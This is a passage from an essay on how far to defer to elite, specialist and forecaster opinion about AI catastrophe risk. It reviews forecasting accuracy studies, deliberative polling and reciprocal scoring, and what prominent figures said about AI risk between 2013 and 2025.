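Beckstead advises giving somewhat more weight to trustworthy people's conclusions and less to their stated reasons, because people can be right without being able to explain why. He repeats a story about villagers in Java who treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. The villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver, which they didn't consider part of the treatment. Eating the liver was what helped, because it is rich in vitamin A. A visiting doctor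 could easily have refuted the villagers' explanation, but parents who then gave up the remedy would have harmed their children.

Another reason comes from Jonah Sinick, whom Beckstead quotes. Capable people often hold a belief because of many weak arguments but mention only one when someone asks. Refuting that one should change their minds very little. For example, a former diplomat might say that AI could never take over because somebody would unplug it. If a specialist explains why that might fail and the diplomat still isn't worried, he may have a dozen other reasons that he hasn't put into words. Some of those reasons might also seem weaker to the specialist than they are, because she thinks in a different style.

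Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, by contrast, had the smartest people he could find challenge his opinions, and wrote that he "never cared much about others' conclusions", only about their reasoning. Beckstead suspects that this helped Dalio get in touch with elite common sense, and that reasoning matters more when dealing with very formidable people. He also thinks that the people most in touch with elite common sense may do better to focus on reasons. That may be true, but readers still have to judge whether they are among those people.

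It may be more useful to ask whether experience has tested the conclusion. The Javanese remedy presumably survived because some children got better, so the custom contained knowledge that nobody could state. Generalists' opinions about AI catastrophe haven't been tested this way, because nobody has suffered for holding the wrong one. A conclusion given without reasons is therefore less likely to contain such knowledge, and Dalio's practice seems the better guide. One exception is that a generalist may draw on experience of failed forecasts without being able to describe it.

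### Whether the imagined group is only oneself

The strongest objection to deferring to a hypothetical opinion is that the more a person improves the group in her imagination, the more she relies on her own judgment. For example, the generalists put the odds at 1 to 100. She supposes that her evidence would multiply their odds by 5, raising the probability to 4.8%. She thinks that with more time they would also appreciate how fast AI is improving, which would multiply the odds by another 5 and raise the probability to 20%. If they stopped worrying about ridicule, she thinks, their odds would increase by a factor of 4, to a probability of 50%. If 50% was her own estimate all along, deferring to them in this way hasn't changed her mind.

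Each step seems modest, and it isn't obvious which ones Muehlhauser's limit rules out. Understanding the pace of progress might be part of having her evidence, or it might require judgment that the generalists lack. Ignoring ridicule is arguably part of trying to be accurate, and Beckstead asks her to assume that the generalists are trying to be accurate.

In the comments under *Common sense as a prior*, Wei Dai raised the related problem that people often have no incentive to reveal their real standards of reasoning, so others can't find out what those standards are. Beckstead agreed that people have to start from their own standards to understand anyone else's, but observed that this is true of any advice to change how they reason. That is a fair answer to the charge that his proposal is incoherent, but it doesn't help someone find out whether she has understood the group or projected her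 own opinions onto it.

A small test that Beckstead describes shows how easily this can happen. He predicted that, on the first three questions he found on Quora, he would prefer the answers of elite common sense to his own, except where he had strong special information. He reported that this was essentially what happened. But he appears to have judged for himself both what elite common sense would answer and which answer was better, so the test couldn't have revealed a mistake in either judgment.

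Actually trying to persuade people is a better check, because real people can refuse to agree. Before a person shows others her material, she can write down how she expects them to respond. If she predicts that six out of ten will move above 10% and only one does, her picture of the group was wrong, and she should then distrust her guesses about people she can't reach. The check is imperfect because she chooses the ten people and writes the material. She may also be tempted to discount anyone she thinks "didn't really understand", so she should count everyone who saw the material.

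### People who will not listen, and people who are too easily moved

Some audiences won't consider an argument at all. Beckstead finds that people have little patience for long, careful discussions of religion, and he admits that his framework is less helpful there and in politics. He doesn't think this is a great loss, because he argues that people try to be accurate when it is in their present interest. Their unwillingness to think carefully about a subject is therefore evidence, in his view, that careful thought about it isn't very useful.

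This argument fails for future dangers. A minister who refuses to read about AI catastrophe may expect to be out of office before it could happen. Her refusal is also little evidence against the material, since she would probably have refused to read it whether its argument was good or bad. The persuader has learned almost nothing about what she would think if she read it, and so has no grounds to assume that she would have agreed. It makes more sense to look for people of similar ability who are willing to listen.

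Agreement that is too easy to win can be as uninformative as a refusal. Beckstead excludes rhetorical techniques that exploit people's biases, because they can produce agreement with almost anything. If a moving speech converts 60% of an audience whether its claim is true or false, each conversion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the claim. Speakers are poor judges of whether their rhetoric had this effect, since a speaker who believes her claim will tend to credit her success to the evidence. To check, she could have someone less gifted present the case in writing, let the best available critic reply, and ask people for their opinions again after some weeks. If most of the converts have returned to their earlier views, her eloquence was probably a large part of why they agreed.

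### Deliberative polls

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate informed opinion without relying on one person's imagination. One is the deliberative poll, associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers gather a random sample of the public, give them balanced information, and have them question experts who disagree and discuss the issue in groups with neutral moderators. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first such poll, for which 301 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss rising crime.

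A more recent one, "America in One Room", is the subject of *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). The event brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states, with a control group of 844, according to *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants were more likely to moderate their political attitudes in the short run. But one of its discussion questions is why people "ultimately went back to their old views".

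*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* interprets such results as people moving towards their considered judgments. The blog post *the “America in One Room” experiment* suggests instead that mixed groups put radicals and their ideas at a disadvantage. If so, a deliberative poll on AI might pull people towards a middling estimate whatever the evidence. Luskin and colleagues examined a version of this worry, looking at how much of the change in people's views came from the influence of the small groups and how much from new information.

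Deliberative polls give evidence to real people, which is much better than imagining their reactions. However, they sample the general public without selecting people for accuracy. This would be easy to change, and researchers have already put the case for AI risk to skilled forecasters. It is harder to decide what counts as balanced information when no profession specialises in the question. The organisers have to choose the arguments and the experts, and they may miss a strong argument that few people know.

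### Simulating an informed public

A cheaper method uses existing surveys. Researchers estimate how opinions differ between well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and then calculate what the whole population would say if everyone were well informed. Suppose 60% of well-informed young men support a policy but only 40% of other young men do. The estimate of informed support among all young men would be 60%.

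In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) compared simulated "fully informed" opinion with actual answers from American election surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that low and uneven political knowledge could significantly distort survey measures of public opinion, making the public appear more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if all citizens were equally well informed. The economist Bryan Caplan has used a similar approach to estimate what the public would believe about economics if it had an economist's training.

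The simulation assumes that knowledge explains the difference between the two groups. If people studied the arguments about AI catastrophe because they were already worried, a simulation could count their worry as an effect of studying and predict that an informed public would be alarmed. The simulation also needs a test of who is well informed, and the two sides would disagree about what the test should include. Finally, it can't include evidence that none of the respondents has seen, though Beckstead's hypothetical was meant for that situation.

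### Rewarding people for predicting an accurate group

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method for questions whose answers nobody can check. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the others to work hard and be accurate, she does best by working hard and reporting what she thinks is true.

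The incentive can fail. In the researchers' example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million. But if they all answered zero without doing any work, none of them would gain by changing her answer. The researchers show that this outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and expects hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since people who have worked hard on it still disagree.

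To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. Some were offered prizes for being close to the true outcome, others were offered prizes for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for those rewarded for matching the outcome, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, people rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than those rewarded for matching the outcome.

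This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes based on the true outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as much closer to proxy scoring, which rewards people for matching a good substitute for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. On a question with no expert field, perhaps nobody in either group will ever learn the answer.

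A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American deaths from Covid each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. However, two groups that share a bias can predict each other well while both are wrong, and these forecasters underestimated total deaths. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year before the end of September.

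In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions about threats to humanity. It is an awkward way to apply Beckstead's proposal, though, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of her answer, since it won't affect theirs. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. A large team helps with an obscure newspaper article, but not with an unpublished experiment that nobody else could find.

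Researchers could get closer to Beckstead's question by giving the unpublished evidence to two panels and rewarding the second for predicting what the first concludes. A person who thinks the evidence is decisive could also enter a prediction. She would find out whether she understands how careful people respond to the evidence, even if nobody learns whether they respond correctly.

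## How accurate elites, forecasters and specialists have been

Knowing what a careful group would conclude is useful only if careful groups are usually right. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophe, but researchers have checked it for questions whose answers are now known, scoring officials, executives, academics and amateur forecasters on subjects from stock prices to nuclear weapons.

### Status, knowledge and a scored record

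High status, general knowledge and a scored record are different things, but people often misread this research by treating them as the same. A general has high status because an army promoted her. A well-read historian has general knowledge, which she can show in conversation. A scored record is a list of someone's past predictions marked against what happened. One person can have all three, but we learn little about people with good scores by studying people with high status. Most of Beckstead's indicators pick out people with high status. Superforecasters qualify by their scores alone, so their success is not evidence that ministers predict well.

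Studies of accuracy often measure calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A well-calibrated person's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Another common measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared distances between stated probabilities and the truth, like those for Adam and Beatrice's estimates about the oak tree. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. If half the statements in a quiz are true, someone who answers 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated.

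### National security officials

Jeffrey Friedman has assembled the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four advanced military education programmes. In most cohorts, more than 90% of officials took part. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

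When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The officials did know something about the subject, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often. They lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too confident. Someone who says 90% and is right 57% of the time can expect a score of

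0.57 × (0.1)² + 0.43 × (0.9)² ≈ 0.354

If she had said 57% instead, her expected score would have been about 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they read was true. Some surveys randomly assigned officials either a question, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or its reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Asking officials for the chance that AI will escape human control may therefore produce a higher figure than asking for the chance that humans will keep control and subtracting the answer from 100%. An interviewer could ask half of the group each way.

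Friedman gave one cohort's survey to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious.

These surveys measured quick, intuitive answers, and more considered work can look different. According to Friedman, an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident, while another study of 199 judgments in American intelligence estimates about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and better judgments later. A minister's remark about AI in an interview is probably more like the survey answers than like a finished intelligence report.

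### Finance executives

Business success is one of Beckstead's indicators, and executives have strong reasons to judge financial risks well. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from ten years of surveys. Chief financial officers answered the surveys every quarter and forecast the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, one year ahead, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Research*. Each gave a range that should have had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

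Nobody can reliably predict the market's return over one year, but the executives could have passed this test by giving ranges wide enough to reflect how little they knew. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred in the right place, they needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when the market was very uncertain, but not enough, and their calibration was worst at those times. They also gave ranges that were too narrow when predicting their own firms' prospects. An executive's familiarity with a subject is therefore little reason to trust her confidence about it.

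### Elected politicians

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for common errors in decision-making. The researchers interviewed hundreds of legislators face to face and asked thousands of citizens the same questions about ordinary policy matters, such as budgets and government loans, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*.

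The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as the citizens. They were more likely to continue a programme because it had already cost a lot of money, and they stuck more closely to whichever policy the researchers had labelled the status quo. Their choices also changed depending on whether the researchers described the same options as gains or losses.

These tests measured politicians' choices, so they don't show how well politicians estimate probabilities. They are more relevant to whether AI calls for costly action now. A politician who prefers the status quo may reject a restriction on AI for that reason alone, and might keep the same restriction if it were already law.

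### Whether elites reason differently from the public

Sheffer's study is one of many in which researchers have given the same experiment to ordinary people and to politicians, officials or military officers. Joshua Kertzer combined 26 of these studies in a meta-analysis, and Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked his results in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Kertzer made 162 comparisons of how strongly the elite and the public reacted to something the experimenters varied. The reactions differed significantly in 39 comparisons, or in 19 after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

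This is only weak evidence that elites and the public think alike, because two groups that don't react to an experimental change will look alike even if they reason differently. Guntermann and Lenz set aside 23 comparisons that they considered unsuitable, such as non-political ones. In the remaining 139, only 28 of the experimental changes had a significant effect on the public and only 30 had one on the elite. In the 30 cases where the elite did react, its reaction differed significantly from the public's 63% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly tends to exaggerate the gap. The experiments therefore leave it unclear how similar the two groups are.

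Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 members of the elite and 20,479 members of the public, surveyed between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) interprets Kertzer's work as showing that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group, not from expertise. This goes a little too far, because adjusting for demographics can also remove differences in knowledge, if the groups that make up the elite are better informed. But it is a good reason to ask who belongs to an elite before attributing its opinion of AI to better judgment.

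Elites can also be wrong about matters close to their work. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If professionals misjudge opinions that pollsters regularly measure, someone guessing what generalists would think if they studied AI should be even less confident.

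In these tests, high-status people were not clearly better calibrated or less biased than the public, which weakens the case for choosing whom to defer to by status. This doesn't give a person a reason to prefer her own opinion, because she is probably overconfident too.

### Specialists in world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years on the best-known test of specialists, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question offered three outcomes, for example that a government would lose strength at the next election, keep its position or gain strength.

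The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. They did worse than simply predicting that recent trends would continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. They were also no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

The "dilettantes" who matched the specialists in Tetlock's study were themselves people with doctorates, working outside their exact area, as a discussion of his book under technicalities and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, points out. Many people instead remember the study as showing that ordinary readers do better than experts. The Long Now Foundation, for instance, describes Tetlock as having reported that "normal news-attentive citizens" routinely surpass pundits. But the less knowledgeable people he tested, a group of Berkeley undergraduates,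 did far worse than the experts. General knowledge therefore seems to have helped a great deal, and additional specialist knowledge to have added little.

Giving every answer an equal chance is also a harder benchmark to beat than it sounds. Collins cites Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. Experts would easily beat random guessing if one option were economic growth of a million per cent. They have less excuse for losing to the simple trend rule, which they could have applied themselves.

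How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combined many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they changed their opinions by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. But the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs.

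The foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when a question was split into detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the experts' average total was 158% and the foxes' was 209%. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up correctly, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Open-minded generalists may similarly overestimate the danger from AI if asked to consider one vivid scenario after another.

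### Specialists over longer periods

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts from the same project, made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Some of the questions could not be fully scored until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell over time, and fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage at the start.

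This may be because nuclear programmes need facilities and years of preparation that a specialist can recognise, whereas borders may change after a sudden political collapse. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results. Their samples were small, forecasters had little time to think, and people counted as experts if they had relevant postgraduate training and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Still, the study is better evidence about distant events than most other forecasting research, and it suggests that specialist knowledge can help even 25 years ahead.

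### Covid-19 forecasts

Specialists had a clearer lead in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts (epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist) and 2,086 members of the British public four questions about the end of 2020. The researchers also looked separately at the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, to see whether the experts were simply better with numbers.

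| Question | Best later estimate | Experts' median | Numerate public's median | Whole public's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts' typical answers were closer on every question. The gap was largest for infections and death rates, and smallest for total deaths, where all three groups were far too low. Total deaths depended partly on what governments and the public would do, which epidemiologists do not specialise in. The true death rates were uncertain, so Recchia and colleagues used later estimates by epidemiologists at Imperial College as the correct answers. This may have favoured people who think as epidemiologists do, but the gap between 9.5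 and 40 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, the numerate public's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5. So the experts' ranges deserved more trust than the public's, but the experts were still much too confident in them. The experts had volunteered through social media, so they may not have been typical of their professions.

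*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in March 2020 healthcare workers predicted the pandemic better than other people did, but still poorly. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two studies of short-term Covid forecasts in which expertise made less difference. Groups of people predicted cases better than the selected mathematical models did, but predicted deaths worse than the models' combined forecast. This was also true when only the self-declared experts were counted.

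### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. Each year, it called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. The superforecasters became more accurate the following year, whereas people who had only been lucky would have slipped back towards the average. This suggests that much of their success was skill.

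According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher than the others on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, thought more open-mindedly, and spent longer deliberating and revising their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped them. General knowledge was therefore one of several things that contributed to a good record.

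Self-reported expertise seems to matter less. Yagudin quotes a later study that found it useless for identifying which forecasters would be consistently accurate. How people revised their forecasts and how far their estimates were from the group's consensus were more promising guides. On a question without an answer, a person could at least use these signs to choose whom to ask, though favoring closeness to the consensus would count against anyone who was right about a danger that most of the group dismissed.

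The project's ordinary volunteers were also overconfident, but less so than the officials in Friedman's surveys. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The volunteers had chosen to enter a forecasting tournament and answered different questions from the officials, so the comparison doesn't show that volunteers have better judgment than officials in general.

### How far trained forecasters beat specialists

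The Good Judgment Project is famous for a claim that its superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The claim spread from a November 2013 newspaper column. People later cited a government study led by Seth Goldstein to support it. The study compared the project with a prediction market, where intelligence analysts bet on events and the prices served as probabilities.

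Goldstein found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence analysts' prediction market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler's *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. That method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Both authors work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they acknowledge that nobody has data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts.

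The two sides also combined their opinions differently. The project polled its forecasters, gave more weight to those with better records and other signs of ability, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Technicalities and Yagudin note that when the project's forecasters used their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% may therefore have come from the way the project pooled its forecasts. The researchers had also tried about twenty methods and selected the best, although several others were almost as accurate.

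Even a fair contest between the two groups wouldn't have shown how forecasters compare with specialists, because the analysts chose which questions to answer and may not have specialized in those subjects. A commenter on the Arb review observes that someone who studies the Horn of Africa may have been predicting the price of the rouble. Analysts may also have given too much weight to information because it was secret.

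Technicalities and Yagudin searched for studies that compared forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier research, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. A lead that small, from so little evidence, doesn't justify ignoring specialists.

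They were much more confident that forecasters do better than the public (99%) and better than simple models (95%). They also gave a 33% chance that becoming a top forecaster is fairly easy, requiring only expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly. If so, someone choosing whom to defer to should look for specialists who have tracked how accurate their forecasts were. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected in a comment that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about them. He added that the company thinks combining forecasters and experts as much as possible gives the best results.

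### Why these results may not carry over

Nearly all these studies used questions that soon had a definite answer. Questions about the distant future that have no expert field usually lack such answers, and there are few old forecasts to show how well people answer them. Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts from the past, and *How feasible is long range forecasting* explains why he learned so little. The predictions were often too vague to judge, the information needed to check them was hard to find, and forecasters had rarely said how confident they were.

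Even careful researchers can struggle to score forecasts on vague questions. Tetlock's team asked whether countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, and still received complaints about how to score some cases. It would be harder to agree on whether AI had "permanently disempowered" humanity. Two generalists who put the probability of that at 2% and 20% may be imagining different events.

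They may also have different periods in mind, and people are bad at converting a risk over one period into a risk over another. If the chance of a disaster is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. A generalist who would agree with an estimate of 1% a year might therefore say 5% for the century without noticing that the two conflict. The officials in Friedman's surveys rarely had this problem, because most of their questions were about the present.

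Scores are also very weak evidence of how well people estimate the chances of rare events. Suppose one group gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 10%. When a disaster fails to happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first group is only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after 32 independent disasters had all failed to happen, and whether AI will destroy humanity is just one question.

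It would also be a mistake to use the errors in these studies to correct people's estimates of AI risk. Statements that Friedman's officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, but this is no reason to raise an official's 10% for AI catastrophe to 32%. In the experiment with reversed questions, exactly half of the possible statements were true, whereas most predictions of unprecedented disaster have been false. The officials moved too far from 50%, but someone judging the chance of a rare disaster may move too far from a much lower starting point, which could make 10% too high.

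Overconfidence probably carries over to forecasts about AI catastrophe. It appeared among officials, executives, academics and volunteers. The officials Friedman studied were even more overconfident about forecasts than about present facts, though the forecasts may have been harder. People who rarely find out whether they were right have less chance to correct themselves, so there is little reason to expect better calibration on AI catastrophe. By contrast, specialists' lead over generalists varied by topic, even within Tetlock's study of long-range forecasts, so comparing AI specialists with generalists on AI requires forecasts about AI.

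Tetlock's team also examined how much its results depended on how history turned out. The specialists' advantage grew when the team scored the old forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when it scored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Specialists had considered such a war less likely than non-specialists had, so the world's luck in avoiding one may have made them look wiser than they were. Similarly, a low estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe will look accurate as long as none has happened, whether or not the estimate was reasonable.

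## What prominent generalists have said about AI risk since 2013

Nobody has a record of scored predictions about AI catastrophe, but it is still possible to take the first step of Beckstead's procedure, which is to find out what trustworthy people believe. Since 2013, prominent generalists have answered surveys, signed statements, made remarks and, when in office, made commitments on behalf of their governments. Most endorsed only the claim that the danger deserves attention, and very little of this evidence shows what share of any group agrees.

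### 2013 to 2016

In 2013, Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by the people already worried about it. He set out a hopeful argument, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman: visible signs would probably appear before human-level AI did, and elites who saw them would take precautions, as they had with asteroids. Muehlhauser wasn't very comforted by this, because he saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signs would appear and thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning.

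In *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser and two interns at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, collected opinions on how elites would handle AI. The philosopher Ken Taylor thought humanity would very probably make a mess of superhuman AI. Jonah Sinick was optimistic, partly because he thought the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. Muehlhauser warned that the quotations represented no particular group, and a commenter called the sample "very locally biased". Several of the people quoted were regulars on LessWrong. The people quoted were predicting how elites would behave, so their opinions are not evidence of what elites believed.

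Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, made a more direct claim in a LessWrong comment from about the same time. He wrote that people like Bill Gates and Peter Norvig had considered the risk but thought it too early to act, and that they would attend to it if they thought human-level AI was close. If he was right, they held off because of timing, not because they dismissed the danger. But this is a second-hand report about two people, and one of them, Norvig, is a specialist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook.

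In 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. In January 2015, Bill Gates wrote that he too was concerned about superintelligence, though he expected the danger to come decades after machines had started doing many people's jobs. All three thought the danger deserved serious study, but none gave a probability for it in these remarks.

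Critics answered that Gates, Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers. The Popular Science article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* claimed that real researchers gave superintelligence a low priority, and asked why anyone should let Gates convince them otherwise. Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that the standard kept changing. Around 2007, people had told him to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in the risk. When Gates, Hawking and Musk announced their concern, people replied that no real expert shared it. He listed eminent AI researchers who did.

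In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, President Obama said that, judging from conversations with his top science advisers, AI with general intelligence was still a reasonably long way off. He thought it was worth thinking about, but he had told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world. He wanted them to worry about hostile people using AI to break into important systems. His remarks are some of the best evidence from this period of what a powerful generalist thought after taking advice.

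### 2023 to 2025

The number of prominent people speaking about AI risk rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, many of them AI researchers or executives. Signers did not have to say how likely they thought extinction was. Bill Gates, for example, signed the statement and wrote an essay that July arguing that the risks of AI were real but manageable.

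The next month, CNN reported a survey of 119 chief executives by Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute. 34% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years, and another 8% said within five. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried. The 42% who saw this potential are weaker support for concern about AI risk than they seem, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI has the potential to cause it.

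In answer to another question, 58% of the executives said people had not overstated the potential catastrophe from AI. Since 58% had also said that AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. The two are hard to reconcile, though these executives may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind. Yale surveyed executives who attended its own event, so the results don't show what chief executives in general thought. Even a random sample of 119 would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

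In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, partly because of problems with controlling them. They agreed to study the risks together and cooperate on policy, but did not commit to slowing AI development.

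The World Economic Forum surveys business leaders, officials, academics and others every year about global risks. In its 2024 report, respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th of more than thirty risks by severity over the next two years, but sixth over ten years. In the 2026 report, they ranked it 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Respondents expected AI to cause more trouble later, but the Forum's category covers harm to individuals, businesses, economies and ecosystems, so a high ranking could reflect worry about unemployment as easily as worry about extinction.

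Two statements in the autumn of 2025 called for more than study. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. The campaign's website lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The dangers named in the call include engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer fears losing control of AI.

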